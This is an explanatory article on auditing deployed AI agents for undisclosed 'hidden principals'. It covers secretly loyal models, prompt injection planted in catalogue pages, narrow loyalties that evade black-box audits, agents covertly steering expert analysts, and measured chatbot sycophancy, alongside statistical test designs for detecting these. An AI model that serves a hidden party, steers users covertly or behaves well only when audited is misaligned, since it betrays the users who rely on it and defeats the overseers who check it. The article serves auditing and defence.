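# End-to-end behavioral auditing of deployed AI agents for hidden principals

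## What is a hidden principal, and why test the whole agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. For example, it might search a database, read the results and then fill in a form. The model is a large set of numbers, its weights, which training has fixed, and on its own it only turns text into more text. Ordinary software supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first word), describes the tools and runs them, keeps notes between sessions, and decides which model handles each request. Everything in a deployed agent except the weights is called the scaffold, and users see almost none of it.

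In law and economics, a principal is a person or organization on whose behalf someone else acts, as a lawyer acts for a client. An AI agent usually has several principals: the user, the company that runs the service and, to some extent, the model's developer. A hidden principal is one whose influence on the agent nobody has disclosed to the people who use or rely on it. In end-to-end behavioral auditing, auditors try to find such a principal by giving the finished agent tasks and watching what it does. In a black-box audit, they see only the inputs and the observable outputs or actions, not the weights, code or hidden prompts.

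A single answer seldom shows whether an agent serves a hidden principal. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of how to train agents to protect a principal against a strategic opponent, treats loyalty as a relation. For example, whether an input manipulates the agent depends on how it shifts the decision relative to the evidence the agent is supposed to use. Disloyalty is relational too, so a recommendation to buy a certain brand of gloves isn't evidence of it until an auditor knows who sells the gloves and what the agent would otherwise have recommended.

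Suppose a group of hospitals uses a purchasing assistant that a small software company built on a large developer's model. Staff ask for supplies, and the assistant compares offers and places the order. For examination gloves, it can choose among four suppliers, A, B, C and D, whose products, prices and delivery terms are equivalent. The hospitals believe the assistant works for them, but supplier A may be its hidden principal. A may also be getting its orders by chance. Because the four offers are equally good, no individual order for A is a mistake, and nobody at the hospitals will have reason to complain about one.

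### One request, from user to result

A ward manager types a request for next month's gloves. The request goes first to the software company's server, where routing code picks the model and configuration that will handle it. This code can already contain a hidden preference, in the form of a rule that sends large orders, or orders from certain hospitals, to a copy of the assistant with different instructions.

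The server then assembles the text that the model will read, and the manager's sentence is usually a small part of it. The system prompt comes first, and it could contain a line that openly favors supplier A. Such a line would be hard to hide at a large AI company, where many employees can read the base prompt, but at a small software company perhaps only two people ever open the file. Next come the tool descriptions, short texts explaining what each tool does and when to use it. One of them could present A's catalogue as the place to look first. The text also includes stored memory. A note that this hospital was pleased with supplier A, which nobody at the hospital wrote, would keep influencing the assistant for as long as it was stored.

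The model's weights affect the tool call it produces next, and training may have left them with a tendency to favor A that no instruction mentions. The tool's code then runs the search and returns a list. That code could put A at the top or leave out D's discount, in which case the model would reason correctly from a doctored list. Other companies often run services in between, such as a marketplace that supplies the offers or a gateway that relays traffic to the model, and they can change what passes through. Some agents also hand parts of the task to subagents, which are further copies of the model working in parallel, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each handoff adds instructions that the user does not read.

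At the end, the manager sees a sentence or two recommending supplier A, with a sensible reason. The trajectory is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool results that came before that recommendation. Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing agents also includes the model's reasoning and intermediate results, and advises running each task several times because outputs vary between runs. An outside auditor may get only the first and last lines of the record and have to infer the rest from many runs.

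### Secret loyalties

Research on this problem has mostly started with the model. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a state, a corporation or an executive at an AI company. They also require that someone caused the loyalty on purpose. Their definition excludes models that drifted into odd preferences during training and models that obey whoever is typing. It doesn't require the loyalty to be in the model's weights. A line in a system prompt can produce the same tendency, so the term extends naturally to a whole agent.

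Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty operates, from activating only on a particular token, password or signal from the environment to having the model check every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed response to whatever it judges best. In the hospital, a loyalty narrow on both dimensions might pick supplier A whenever an order contains a certain product code. If the trigger stayed narrow but the assistant could choose its actions, it might use a contract renewal to find fault with B's delivery record or to suggest a specification that only A can meet. An assistant with a loyalty broad on both dimensions would look for such openings in every task, including tasks unrelated to gloves.

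Activation breadth determines how often a test will trigger the loyalty, and action breadth determines how many kinds of behavior the auditor has to recognize as favoritism. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models in the laboratory with loyalties that are narrow on both dimensions. Whether anyone can build broad loyalties with current methods is an open question.

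Their definition is also exact enough to write down. Let *c* be the activation condition, the circumstances in which the loyalty changes behavior, and let P₀ be the probabilities for a baseline model without the loyalty. Then

P(favors A | *c*) > P₀(favors A | *c*), while P(favors A | not *c*) = P₀(favors A | not *c*).

The equality on the right makes the narrow case hard to test, because any test that fails to produce *c* compares two systems that behave alike.

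*AI Integrity* (2026) profiles nation states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorists as possible attackers. The routes it lists include network intrusion, recruited insiders, poisoned public datasets and direct access to training infrastructure. But a supplier who wants to sell more gloves would need only someone at the software company with permission to edit a configuration file.

### What is not a hidden principal

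Companies routinely instruct the agents they deploy, mostly in prompts that users never see. The hospital assistant may be told to stick to medical supplies and to prefer firms with a framework contract. These instructions do not involve a hidden principal, even if their wording is confidential, because they serve the hospital, and the hospital knows that the assistant is there to serve it. An undisclosed commission from supplier A does involve one, even if such commissions are common in the trade. The case is less clear when a software company steers orders toward its own subsidiary. Some users will have guessed this and others will not, and testing the assistant cannot settle what they had a right to expect.

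Disclosure changes the classification even when the behavior stays the same. If supplier A pays for the top position and a label next to the offer discloses this to the purchaser, the arrangement is sponsorship. The hospital can object to such an arrangement only if it knows about it. Kwon and colleagues make a corresponding distinction for models, arguing that an overt loyalty, such as a directive in the developer's published specification of how the model should behave, is open to governance, market pressure and public scrutiny in a way that a secret one is not.

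An agent can also be biased with nobody behind it. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied products' attributes and how a shop presented them, and watched what shopping agents bought. The choices shifted strongly with price, ratings, small nudges and the order of the options. So supplier A might win most of the glove orders just because the database sorts alphabetically, and an auditor has to rule that out before saying anything about loyalty.

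An outside attack differs in that it enters through the content of a task, and the attacker has no part in building or running the agent. The software developer Simon Willison discusses demonstrations in which an AI browser takes text on a web page for instructions; in one, the agent went to the user's mailbox. The two cases are harder to tell apart when supplier A plants such text in its own catalogue page. The hospital would see the same result, too many orders for A, but the software company would then be a victim too.

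### Three claims, and what each one needs

An auditor who suspects supplier A can make claims of three strengths, and it matters a good deal which of them the evidence supports.

The weakest claim is that the deployed assistant behaves differently from some reference. To support it, the auditor must show a difference larger than run-to-run variation would explain. The reference may be the bare model, meaning the same model queried without the production scaffold, or the same assistant with one thing changed. Such differences are common and often innocent, because a scaffold is meant to change behavior.

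To claim that the difference favors someone, the auditor must show that the advantage is tied to supplier A itself. It should persist when A moves down the list or sells a different product, and it should disappear when an equally well-known rival takes A's place. The auditor must also check that A gains, because more mentions in the assistant's answers are of little use to a supplier if the orders go elsewhere.

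An agent's behavior alone rarely proves that someone intended the favoritism and concealed it. When xAI's chatbot Grok consulted Elon Musk's views on some sensitive questions, for instance, xAI described this as unintended, and Grok's answers could not show otherwise. Proof of intent usually comes from a prompt with a known author, a dated code change, a contract, an email or a witness. Behavior can still make intent seem more or less likely. For example, a preference for A that disappears whenever an inspector logs in is hard to produce by accident. Asking the assistant whether it favors anyone gives weak evidence either way. If the search tool reorders the offers before the model receives them, the model's denial will not be deceptive, but it will be wrong because the model has no information about the reordering.

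A hospital may not need to establish intent, because it can stop using the assistant once it knows that orders favor A for no good reason. A regulator who wants to punish someone needs much more evidence.

### Why inspecting the model is not enough

Suppose the large developer opens its model to inspectors, and they find no trace of a preference among glove suppliers. Even if they are right, the hospital's agent could still favor supplier A, because the preference could be in the routing rule, the memory or the search code, none of which the inspectors examined. Similarly, someone who reads every prompt and every line of the scaffold will miss a preference in the model's weights. Testing the whole agent covers both cases, because the favoritism has to affect the agent's actions to benefit supplier A. However, a positive result does not show which layer produced the favoritism.

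An experiment that Anthropic published on October 27, 2026 clearly shows why auditors should test the whole agent, although its designers were studying a different question. Fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code, running on the model Claude Opus 4.8, and each copy of the agent leaned toward particular options. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the researchers set those leans at random through a hidden system prompt. Two analysts could therefore get opposite advice from identical weights, and inspecting Opus 4.8 alone would have found neither lean.

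### Why users are poor detectors

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tested whether experts really make the important decisions when they work with an agent. The analysts, all practitioners of causal inference, had to estimate how an advisory program had affected the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it. The task included four choices of method where both options were defensible, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The agent was told to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the agent's instructions.

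The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin compare this with 50%, because a coin flip decided the agent's side and an analyst who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time. A match rate of 86% means that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent pushed it than when the agent pushed its rival (twice 86, minus 100). Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

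The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favored expanding the program, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the assigned leans alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. The most likely explanation is that much of the influence came earlier, when the choice of method shaped the estimate, which then shaped the recommendation. A purchasing assistant could similarly influence the choice of supplier by deciding what counts as reliable delivery, without interfering in the comparison itself.

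The analysts' descriptions of their own work bear most directly on detection. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those who answered the closing questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An investigator who interviewed the analysts about undue influence would mostly have heard fluent, sincere reasons that made no reference to an agent.

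The result comes from only one task, with agents deliberately set to push one side, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* points out. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Nobody warned the analysts to look for bias, so the experiment does not show how well a suspicious user would do. The agents also did not lie. A hidden principal whose agent lied might have more influence, or the agent might leave errors that an expert would catch. The glove orders are closer to the honest case, because an agent can favor one of four equivalent suppliers without saying anything false.

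The agent may also have helped the analysts, which makes their satisfaction an even worse guide, because an assistant can be both useful and biased. Analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and three of the 50 made serious errors of method. Eleven others who worked without an agent took 90 minutes, and six of them made such errors. These eleven had chosen to work unaided and had less experience on average, so Mediafax rightly repeats the researchers' warning against attributing the difference to the agent.

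Users also fail to notice when an agent with no hidden principal serves them badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of volunteers. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, and in two of them some participants were unknowingly represented by a weaker model. Those participants got worse deals. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, they still rated fairness almost the same as participants with the stronger model did, at 4.06 against 4.05.

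Asking a person to approve each step helps less than one might hope. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission, and its remedy in Claude Code is to show the whole plan once, before anything happens. That probably gives better oversight of strategy. But the ward manager would see the same plan, to compare the four suppliers, choose the best offer and place the order, whether or not supplier A had arranged to win.

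## How do you compare a deployed agent with the same model on its own?

Hospital staff are unlikely to notice a preference for supplier A, so an auditor has to measure it. In a differential test, the auditor gives the same tasks to two systems, or to one system with and without a single change, and checks whether the behavior differs. The most direct version compares the finished purchasing assistant with the same model on its own.

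Suppose that, when all four glove offers are equivalent, the bare model would pick supplier A in 25% of orders in the long run and the assistant would pick it in 33%. The auditor does not know these rates and has to work out from a limited number of orders whether they differ and, if so, whether the scaffold is responsible.

### Running the two arms

The procedure resembles a clinical trial. The auditor chooses a reference and gives it the same tasks and tools as the deployed agent. The auditor then operates both at the same time, randomizes the order of offers and runs, repeats the tasks many times, scores what each one did, and tests for a difference. Most of the work goes into ensuring that only the scaffold differs.

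A bare model can't order gloves by itself, so the auditor has to write a small scaffold for it, with a search tool, an ordering tool and a plain description of each. This scaffold may not be neutral either. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six models' tool choices with and without a generic agent-framework prompt. For two of the six, the prompt changed the choices enough for a statistical test to detect. So it makes sense to write two or three plain scaffolds and check that the bare model orders from A about equally often with each.

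The wording of a task can also favor someone. In AgentProv's tasks, competing tools have descriptions of the same length and structure, and the request mentions scheduling a meeting without naming any calendar product. The glove offers should be written the same way. The two arms should also use the same sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, investigated odd benchmark scores reported by users. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings explained a significant portion of them. Moonshot's test kit now checks a host's settings first.

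Cherep and colleagues found that shopping agents respond strongly to the order of options, so each run should list the four suppliers in a new random order, and both arms should get the same lists. Sometimes the auditor can't control the order because the assistant's own search tool produces the list. The ordering is then part of the scaffold and belongs in the comparison.

Timing can produce a difference too. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code for some users but did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that each change reached a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. An auditor who had tested the bare model in February and the product in April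 could not have told whether a difference came from the permanent scaffold or from that month's mistakes. The models behind APIs change as well, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that hardly anyone monitors this, because most checks cost too much to run regularly. If a coin flip decides whether the product or the bare model is tested next, any such change affects both sets of results about equally.

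Each run should normally start in a fresh session, so that one order cannot influence the next. But a test made entirely of fresh sessions would have missed one of Anthropic's three problems, a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. It would also miss a note planted in the purchasing assistant's memory. A second batch of runs, through an account with some history, tests that memory.

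The auditor should score the order the assistant placed and ignore how warmly it described each supplier. The outcome categories should be set in advance and include "no order" and "malformed order". AgentProv counts both kinds of failure as outcomes. An auditor who discarded them would miss an assistant that favors A by sometimes failing to complete an order from B.

### Which reference?

To compare an assistant with the same model on its own, an auditor must know which model the assistant runs on. If the software company names the wrong one, the auditor will compare two different models and almost certainly find a difference. The auditor can partly check the model's identity from the assistant's behavior. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave agents awkward strings that models tend to garble when copying them into a tool call, and recorded how each agent repaired the failed call.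 The failures and repairs identified the right model among six in 96% of trials, although a prompt told five of them to claim to be GPT-4o. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents small programming tasks and recorded behavior such as whether an agent tested its own changes and how it reacted to a temporary failure. They identified the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on which of three coding programs ran the model.

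In both studies, the researchers controlled the software around the model. Wang, Xie and colleagues used separate reference data for each coding program because the same model may act differently in each, and they say they did not test unknown software. The purchasing assistant falls into that untested category because its scaffold is secret. These methods can support a company's statement about its model, but an auditor shouldn't rely on them alone.

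Once the auditor knows the model, there are three main candidates for the reference. For a closed model, an outsider can usually get only the developer's official API. This API bypasses the software company and anyone relaying its traffic, but it may still add text to the prompt. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, which means that OpenAI was adding text the caller had not written. This does little harm if the software company uses the same API, because the deployed agent and the reference then both receive the addition.

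If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run a copy locally. This copy stays fixed, has no hidden prompt, and lets the auditor see the probability of each possible next word. But the software company may run the same weights in different software, or in a compressed form that saves memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured quite large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, and concluded that software differences can produce false results. A trial run against a second trusted host would show how large such differences are before the auditor blames a scaffold for them.

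The most informative reference is the software company's own staging copy, a private duplicate that developers use to try out changes. The auditor can remove parts of its scaffold one at a time, such as the system prompt, the stored memory and the routing rule. If A's share falls from 33% to 25% when one part is removed, the auditor has probably found the source. Anthropic used this method on Claude Code, removing lines of the system prompt one at a time. It found that an instruction to keep replies short had lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%, after weeks of internal testing had shown no problem.

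Removing pieces one at a time can mislead when two of them have the same effect. If the system prompt favors A and the search tool also lists A first, removing either one may leave A's share unchanged. Adding the pieces one at a time to the bare model guards against this. A larger problem is that the company under suspicion supplies the staging copy. Before removing anything, the auditor should check that the complete copy behaves the same as the public assistant. The two can differ even when the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic's staff, for example, had partly been using a version meant for testing new features, and the company later promised that more of them would use the exact public version.

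### Is the gap real, and how many runs does it take?

Two fair coins tossed 50 times each will rarely show the same number of heads. Similarly, two arms of an audit will rarely order from A equally often, even if there is no real difference between them. Two-sample testing is a way to decide when a gap is too large to attribute to chance.

The null hypothesis is that both arms have the same underlying rate of choosing A. The auditor sets a threshold that the measured gap would exceed only 5% of the time if the null hypothesis were true. A gap above the threshold counts as a real difference, so one honest assistant in twenty will fail the test. The power of the test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

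With 500 runs per arm and rates of roughly 25% to 33%, the measured gap between the arms has a standard error (its typical random deviation from the true gap) of about 2.9 percentage points. The threshold is 1.96 times that, or 5.6 points. The true gap in the glove example is 8 points, so about 80% of measured gaps will exceed the threshold. With only 50 runs per arm, the threshold rises to nearly 18 points, and the auditor would detect the favoritism about one time in seven.

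*Statistical primer*, a guide to choosing sample sizes, gives the general formula. For two rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of runs needed in each arm is

n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 1.960 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.842 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.25, p₂ = 0.33 and p̄ = 0.29, the numerator is about 3.226 and the denominator is 0.0064, so n is 504 runs per arm. For comparison, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 295 per group for telling 20% from 30%. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, subtle favoritism takes many more runs to detect. If the assistant chose A in 29% of orders instead of 33%, the auditor would need about 1,900 runs per arm.

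If an audit of 500 runs per arm matched the true rates, it would count 125 orders for A from the bare model and 165 from the assistant. If the two actually ordered A equally often, chance would produce a gap that large about five times in a thousand. The estimate would still be rough, since the data would fit any true gap between about 2 and 14 percentage points.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent. Sending one request 500 times to each arm would show a lot about that request and very little about others, so it would be better to send 50 different requests ten times each to each arm. Counting related runs separately can also inflate the sample size. Wang, Xie and colleagues run six variants of their programming tasks to produce one fingerprint of a model, and count the six as one sample.

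### Comparing whole patterns of choice

The calculation so far covers only A's share of orders, which suits an auditor who already suspects A. An auditor without a suspect needs a test that can detect any change in how orders are split among the suppliers, but such a test is less likely to detect a particular change than one aimed at it. If A gains its extra orders equally from B, C and D, a standard test across all four suppliers would detect the change in fewer than two out of three audits at 500 runs per arm, compared with four out of five for the test aimed at A.

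AgentProv, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, tests whether an API provider is really serving the model it advertises. They give the model a request and several tools that would do the job equally well, such as four differently named tools for adding an event to a calendar, and record which one it calls. No tool is better than another, so the model's choice reflects its habit.

To compare two sets of choices, AgentProv uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In general, the MMD compares how similar two results from the same arm are, on average, with how similar two results from different arms are. In AgentProv, two results count as similar (1) if they come from the same request and the model chose the same tool, and as dissimilar (0) otherwise. With this rule, the squared MMD becomes a squared distance between frequencies:

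T = (1/K²) × Σ (pₖₐ − qₖₐ)²

Here K is the number of request templates, pₖₐ is how often the reference chose option *a* on template *k*, and qₖₐ is how often the system under test chose it. The sum runs over every option of every template. T is zero if the two sets of frequencies match exactly.

For a single glove request with four suppliers, the bare model's true rates are 25% each, while the assistant's are 33% for A and about 22.3% for each of the others. The squared differences add up to 0.0085. With 50 runs per arm, chance alone would give an average T of about 0.03, more than three times that sum. With 500 runs per arm, it would give about 0.003. An auditor therefore can't interpret T without knowing what values it takes when the true rates are the same.

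A permutation test supplies those values from the data already collected. Suppose the bare model and the assistant have each handled the same glove request ten times. The auditor pools the 20 orders, splits them at random into two groups of ten, does the same for every other request, and computes T for these artificial groups. If the two arms behave alike, it doesn't matter which arm produced an order, so the true T should look like one of the shuffled values. AgentProv repeats the shuffle 1,000 times and reports a difference if the true T exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. The shuffling has to stay within each request, because a model may have quite different habits for gloves and for syringes.

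### What the tests have shown

Wang, Zhao and colleagues sampled each of 20 templates 50 times, for a total of 1,000 queries per system, which costs less than a dollar at typical prices. Their test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and produced no false positives when each model was compared with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine closed OpenAI models. With only five samples per template, it distinguished just 66% of the 630 open-weight pairs. Differences between models are probably larger than the bias a scaffold adds toward one supplier, so an auditor of the purchasing assistant should not assume that 1,000 queries are enough.

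The main alternatives to AgentProv compare text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) also uses the MMD with a threshold set by simulation or shuffling, but it measures how similar two answers are by how many characters or tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) match at the same positions. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed, watermarked and otherwise altered models. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models.

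*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the system being audited. The auditor draws 100 answers to the same prompt from a trusted local copy, scores every answer by how unexpected its words are under that copy, and finds where the system's answer ranks among the hundred. If the two systems are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over 100 prompts. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a provider to recognize the audit and behave well for it. As *DiFR* (2025) notes, however, this test needs the reference model's internal probabilities, while Model Equality Testing needs only text.

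Wang, Zhao and colleagues checked how the tests handle an honest provider that only adds a system prompt. They tried three prompts on each of five small models: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, so every report of a different model was a false alarm. AgentProv raised a false alarm in one of the 15 tests (7%), Model Equality Testing in ten (67%) and the rank-based test in eight (53%). The last column of the table shows the false alarms with the agent-framework prompt described earlier.

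| Test | What it compares | What it needs from the reference | False alarms with added prompts | False alarms with an agent-framework prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProv | Which tool the model calls | Tool calls | 1 of 15 | 2 of 6 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text, position by position | Text | 10 of 15 | 4 of 6 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | How unexpected the text is | Text and token probabilities | 8 of 15 | 6 of 6 |

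One false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true rate of 30%, and the five models had at most 1.7 billion parameters each, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents. AgentProv also did worse with the agent-framework prompt, which is closer to a real scaffold than the other three. Looking at actions doesn't explain all of AgentProv's advantage. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also adapted a fourth method, LLMmap, which compares the general content of answers instead of their exact characters, and it raised only three false alarms in 15. Exact text matching is fragile for reasons unrelated to prompts, too. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged one commercial host in every trial when the host dropped the space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, it flagged the host in 21% of trials.

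### Why an auditor wants both kinds of test

Wang, Zhao and colleagues treat sensitivity to prompts as a defect because they want to identify which model is running. For an auditor looking for a hidden principal, that sensitivity is useful, since the principal may be in the system prompt. This suggests that the two kinds of test complement each other, although these studies did not test that inference. A test that barely reacts to prompts checks which model is running, and one that does react can expose the scaffold. If only the prompt-sensitive test finds a difference, the most likely explanation is that the agent runs the expected model with something added around it. If both tests find a difference, the auditor should doubt the reference before drawing conclusions about the scaffold.

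Some evidence suggests that prompts leave traces an outsider can find. Zhu and colleagues' test reliably detected hidden prompts designed to remove a model's restrictions, in all six combinations of model and prompt tested. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) used 25 queries to detect whether a service had copied someone else's system prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its detector scored 0.876 when the same model ran both prompts. But on one task, adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the score from 0.978 to 0.547. The study didn't cover agents that use tools.

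Text tests are therefore easy to trigger by accident and may be easy to evade deliberately. They also don't suit the purchasing assistant well. It is already known to have a system prompt, so a test that reacts to any prompt would flag it even for something as harmless as a polite greeting. The assistant would also probably refuse the task Gao and colleagues set, which is to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia. AgentProv is hard to apply for a different reason, because it requires the auditor to give the model a set of tools and the assistant already has its own.

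The auditor can keep AgentProv's statistics but change the choices to orders for gloves, syringes and bandages, with equivalent offers for each. This gives the same kind of frequency table. An instruction to prefer A would directly affect these orders, which should hardly change with an instruction about tone, so the test is sensitive to the part of the scaffold that matters to the hospital. If the software company will confirm which model it uses and let the auditor query that model through the company's own account with a set of neutral tools, the auditor can check the company's claim with the original AgentProv test.

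### What cancels out

Comparing the two arms can't reveal a preference that they share. If someone had trained the preference for A into the model's weights, the bare model and the assistant would both pick A in 33% of orders, and the gap would be zero. More runs would only make the auditor more certain that the two arms behave alike. The bare model can stand in for P₀, the loyalty-free baseline in the definition of a secret loyalty, only if its weights contain no hidden loyalty, which the test doesn't check.

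The same thing happens with shared tools. If the auditor lets the bare model use the software company's search tool, and that tool puts A at the top, both arms will work from the doctored list. If the bare model instead gets a neutral search tool written by the auditor, the doctoring will show up as a difference between the arms. A marketplace that supplies offers to both arms can hide a preference in the same way. The auditor has to decide whether to trust or replace each component that both arms use.

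A loyalty in the weights does not always cancel out in this comparison. It may activate only in response to something the scaffold provides, such as the hospital group's name in the system prompt. The bare model never receives the name and stays at 25%, while the assistant rises to 33%. The auditor would find the gap and might well blame the software company. Removing the scaffold piece by piece would seem to confirm this, because the preference would vanish along with the line containing the name. If removing an innocent-looking line makes the preference vanish, the auditor should test the same line with a different model. If the preference does not appear there, the first model's weights are the more likely source.

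A different reference can make up for some of this. The auditor could compare the bare model with another developer's model, but AgentProv separated all 630 pairs of models it tried, so one would expect two models to differ even if both are honest. Because the four offers are equivalent, the auditor could also compare the bare model with the 25% that a buyer with no preference would give each supplier. This takes only about 240 runs, because one side of the comparison is a fixed number. But ordinary models have favorites among equivalent options, which is why AgentProv works. A bare model that chose A in 33% of orders might be loyal to A, or it might favor A because its training text mentioned that brand most often.

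## How much do products differ from their models for ordinary reasons?

The bare model and the finished assistant will rarely behave alike, even if supplier A has nothing to do with either. An auditor who finds a difference therefore learns little from it without knowing how much products with no hidden principal usually differ from their models. Researchers have measured this difference mostly for consumer chatbots. A chatbot's website, like the purchasing assistant, is a product that puts a model inside a scaffold outsiders cannot see. But chatbots mostly answer questions rather than place orders, so these studies can only suggest how large the ordinary difference might be for a purchasing assistant.

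### Seven chatbots compared with their APIs

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University report the most carefully controlled comparison in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, each through both its website and the closest matching API. The questions came from nine benchmarks (standard test sets with agreed scoring). Six cover general abilities such as arithmetic and science, and the other three cover social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy (a model's tendency to side with the user). Each system answered every question five times through each route.

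Most of the work went into ruling out ordinary explanations for differences between the products and their models. The researchers sent everything from one network and gave all accounts with the same provider the same subscription, so that the provider had less reason to route them differently. They switched off memory, opened a new chat for every question and started each trial in a clean browser. They also switched off tools such as web search, except for Gemini, where this was impossible, so they told the model not to search on both the website and the API. For each question, their software waited until every session was ready, then sent it to the websites and APIs within seconds of each other. In extra checks, the researchers found no significant difference between accounts, and the time of day explained almost none of the variation in correctness.

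The APIs still scored higher, by 3.4 percentage points on average, and all seven systems did worse through their websites. The gap was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and the website did better in two of those 42. Some gaps were much larger than average. On one commonsense benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking answered 94% of questions correctly through the API and 75% through the website.

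Answers were also slightly less consistent through the websites. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the APIs. In a purchasing audit, lower consistency could be mistaken for favoritism. Suppose the bare model buys bandages from B in 70% of orders and from A, C and D in 10% each. A scaffold that only made the choice more random would move all four shares toward 25%, so A would gain orders even though nobody had favored it.

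Wang and colleagues also ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by website score. The average rank correlation between the two orders was 0.52, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Part of the disagreement is noise among systems with nearly equal scores. The correlation was only 0.11 on a benchmark where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on one where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Four equivalent glove suppliers are nearly tied by design, so a small, innocent change in the scaffold could easily change which of them sells the most.

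### Gaps in both directions

Studies of attitude and judgment are more relevant to favoritism than tests of accuracy, because the model has to take a side. The largest gap in the Stanford study was in sycophancy. The researchers described a quarrel to the model twice, once from each party's point of view, and counted how often it told both parties they were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 27% of the quarrels through the API and 56% through the website.

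Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used the same measure and three others on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and collected 57,000 responses. The websites were generally more sycophantic than the APIs, perhaps because companies instruct their consumer products to be warm. On the quarrels, however, DeepSeek sided with both parties more often through the API (82.3% of cases) than through the website (43%).

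The direction of the difference between product and API can even change between two models from one company. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as treating a delusion as true, through the API as through the chat interface. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller, and the chat interface showed more harmful behavior. A closer match would have been expected, because OpenAI's documentation presents the two API versions as a way to study how the chatbot behaves. But the researchers had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and they sent their API requests through OpenRouter, an intermediary for many models. This may have affected the results, since another group stopped using OpenRouter after finding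 differences of up to 10 points, on a 100-point scale, from the developers' own APIs.

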